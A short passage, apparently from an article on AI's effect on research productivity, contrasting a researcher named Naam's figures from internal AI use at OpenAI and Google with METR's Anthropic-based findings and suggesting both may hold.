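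Naam gives sceptics figures from the everyday use of AI inside OpenAI and Google. These don't depend on METR's access to Anthropic or on assumptions about how fast the world changes. He says he used little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His findings and METR's could both be correct if AI has greatly accelerated well-specified research at Anthropic but still struggles with long, messy tasks at OpenAI and Google.
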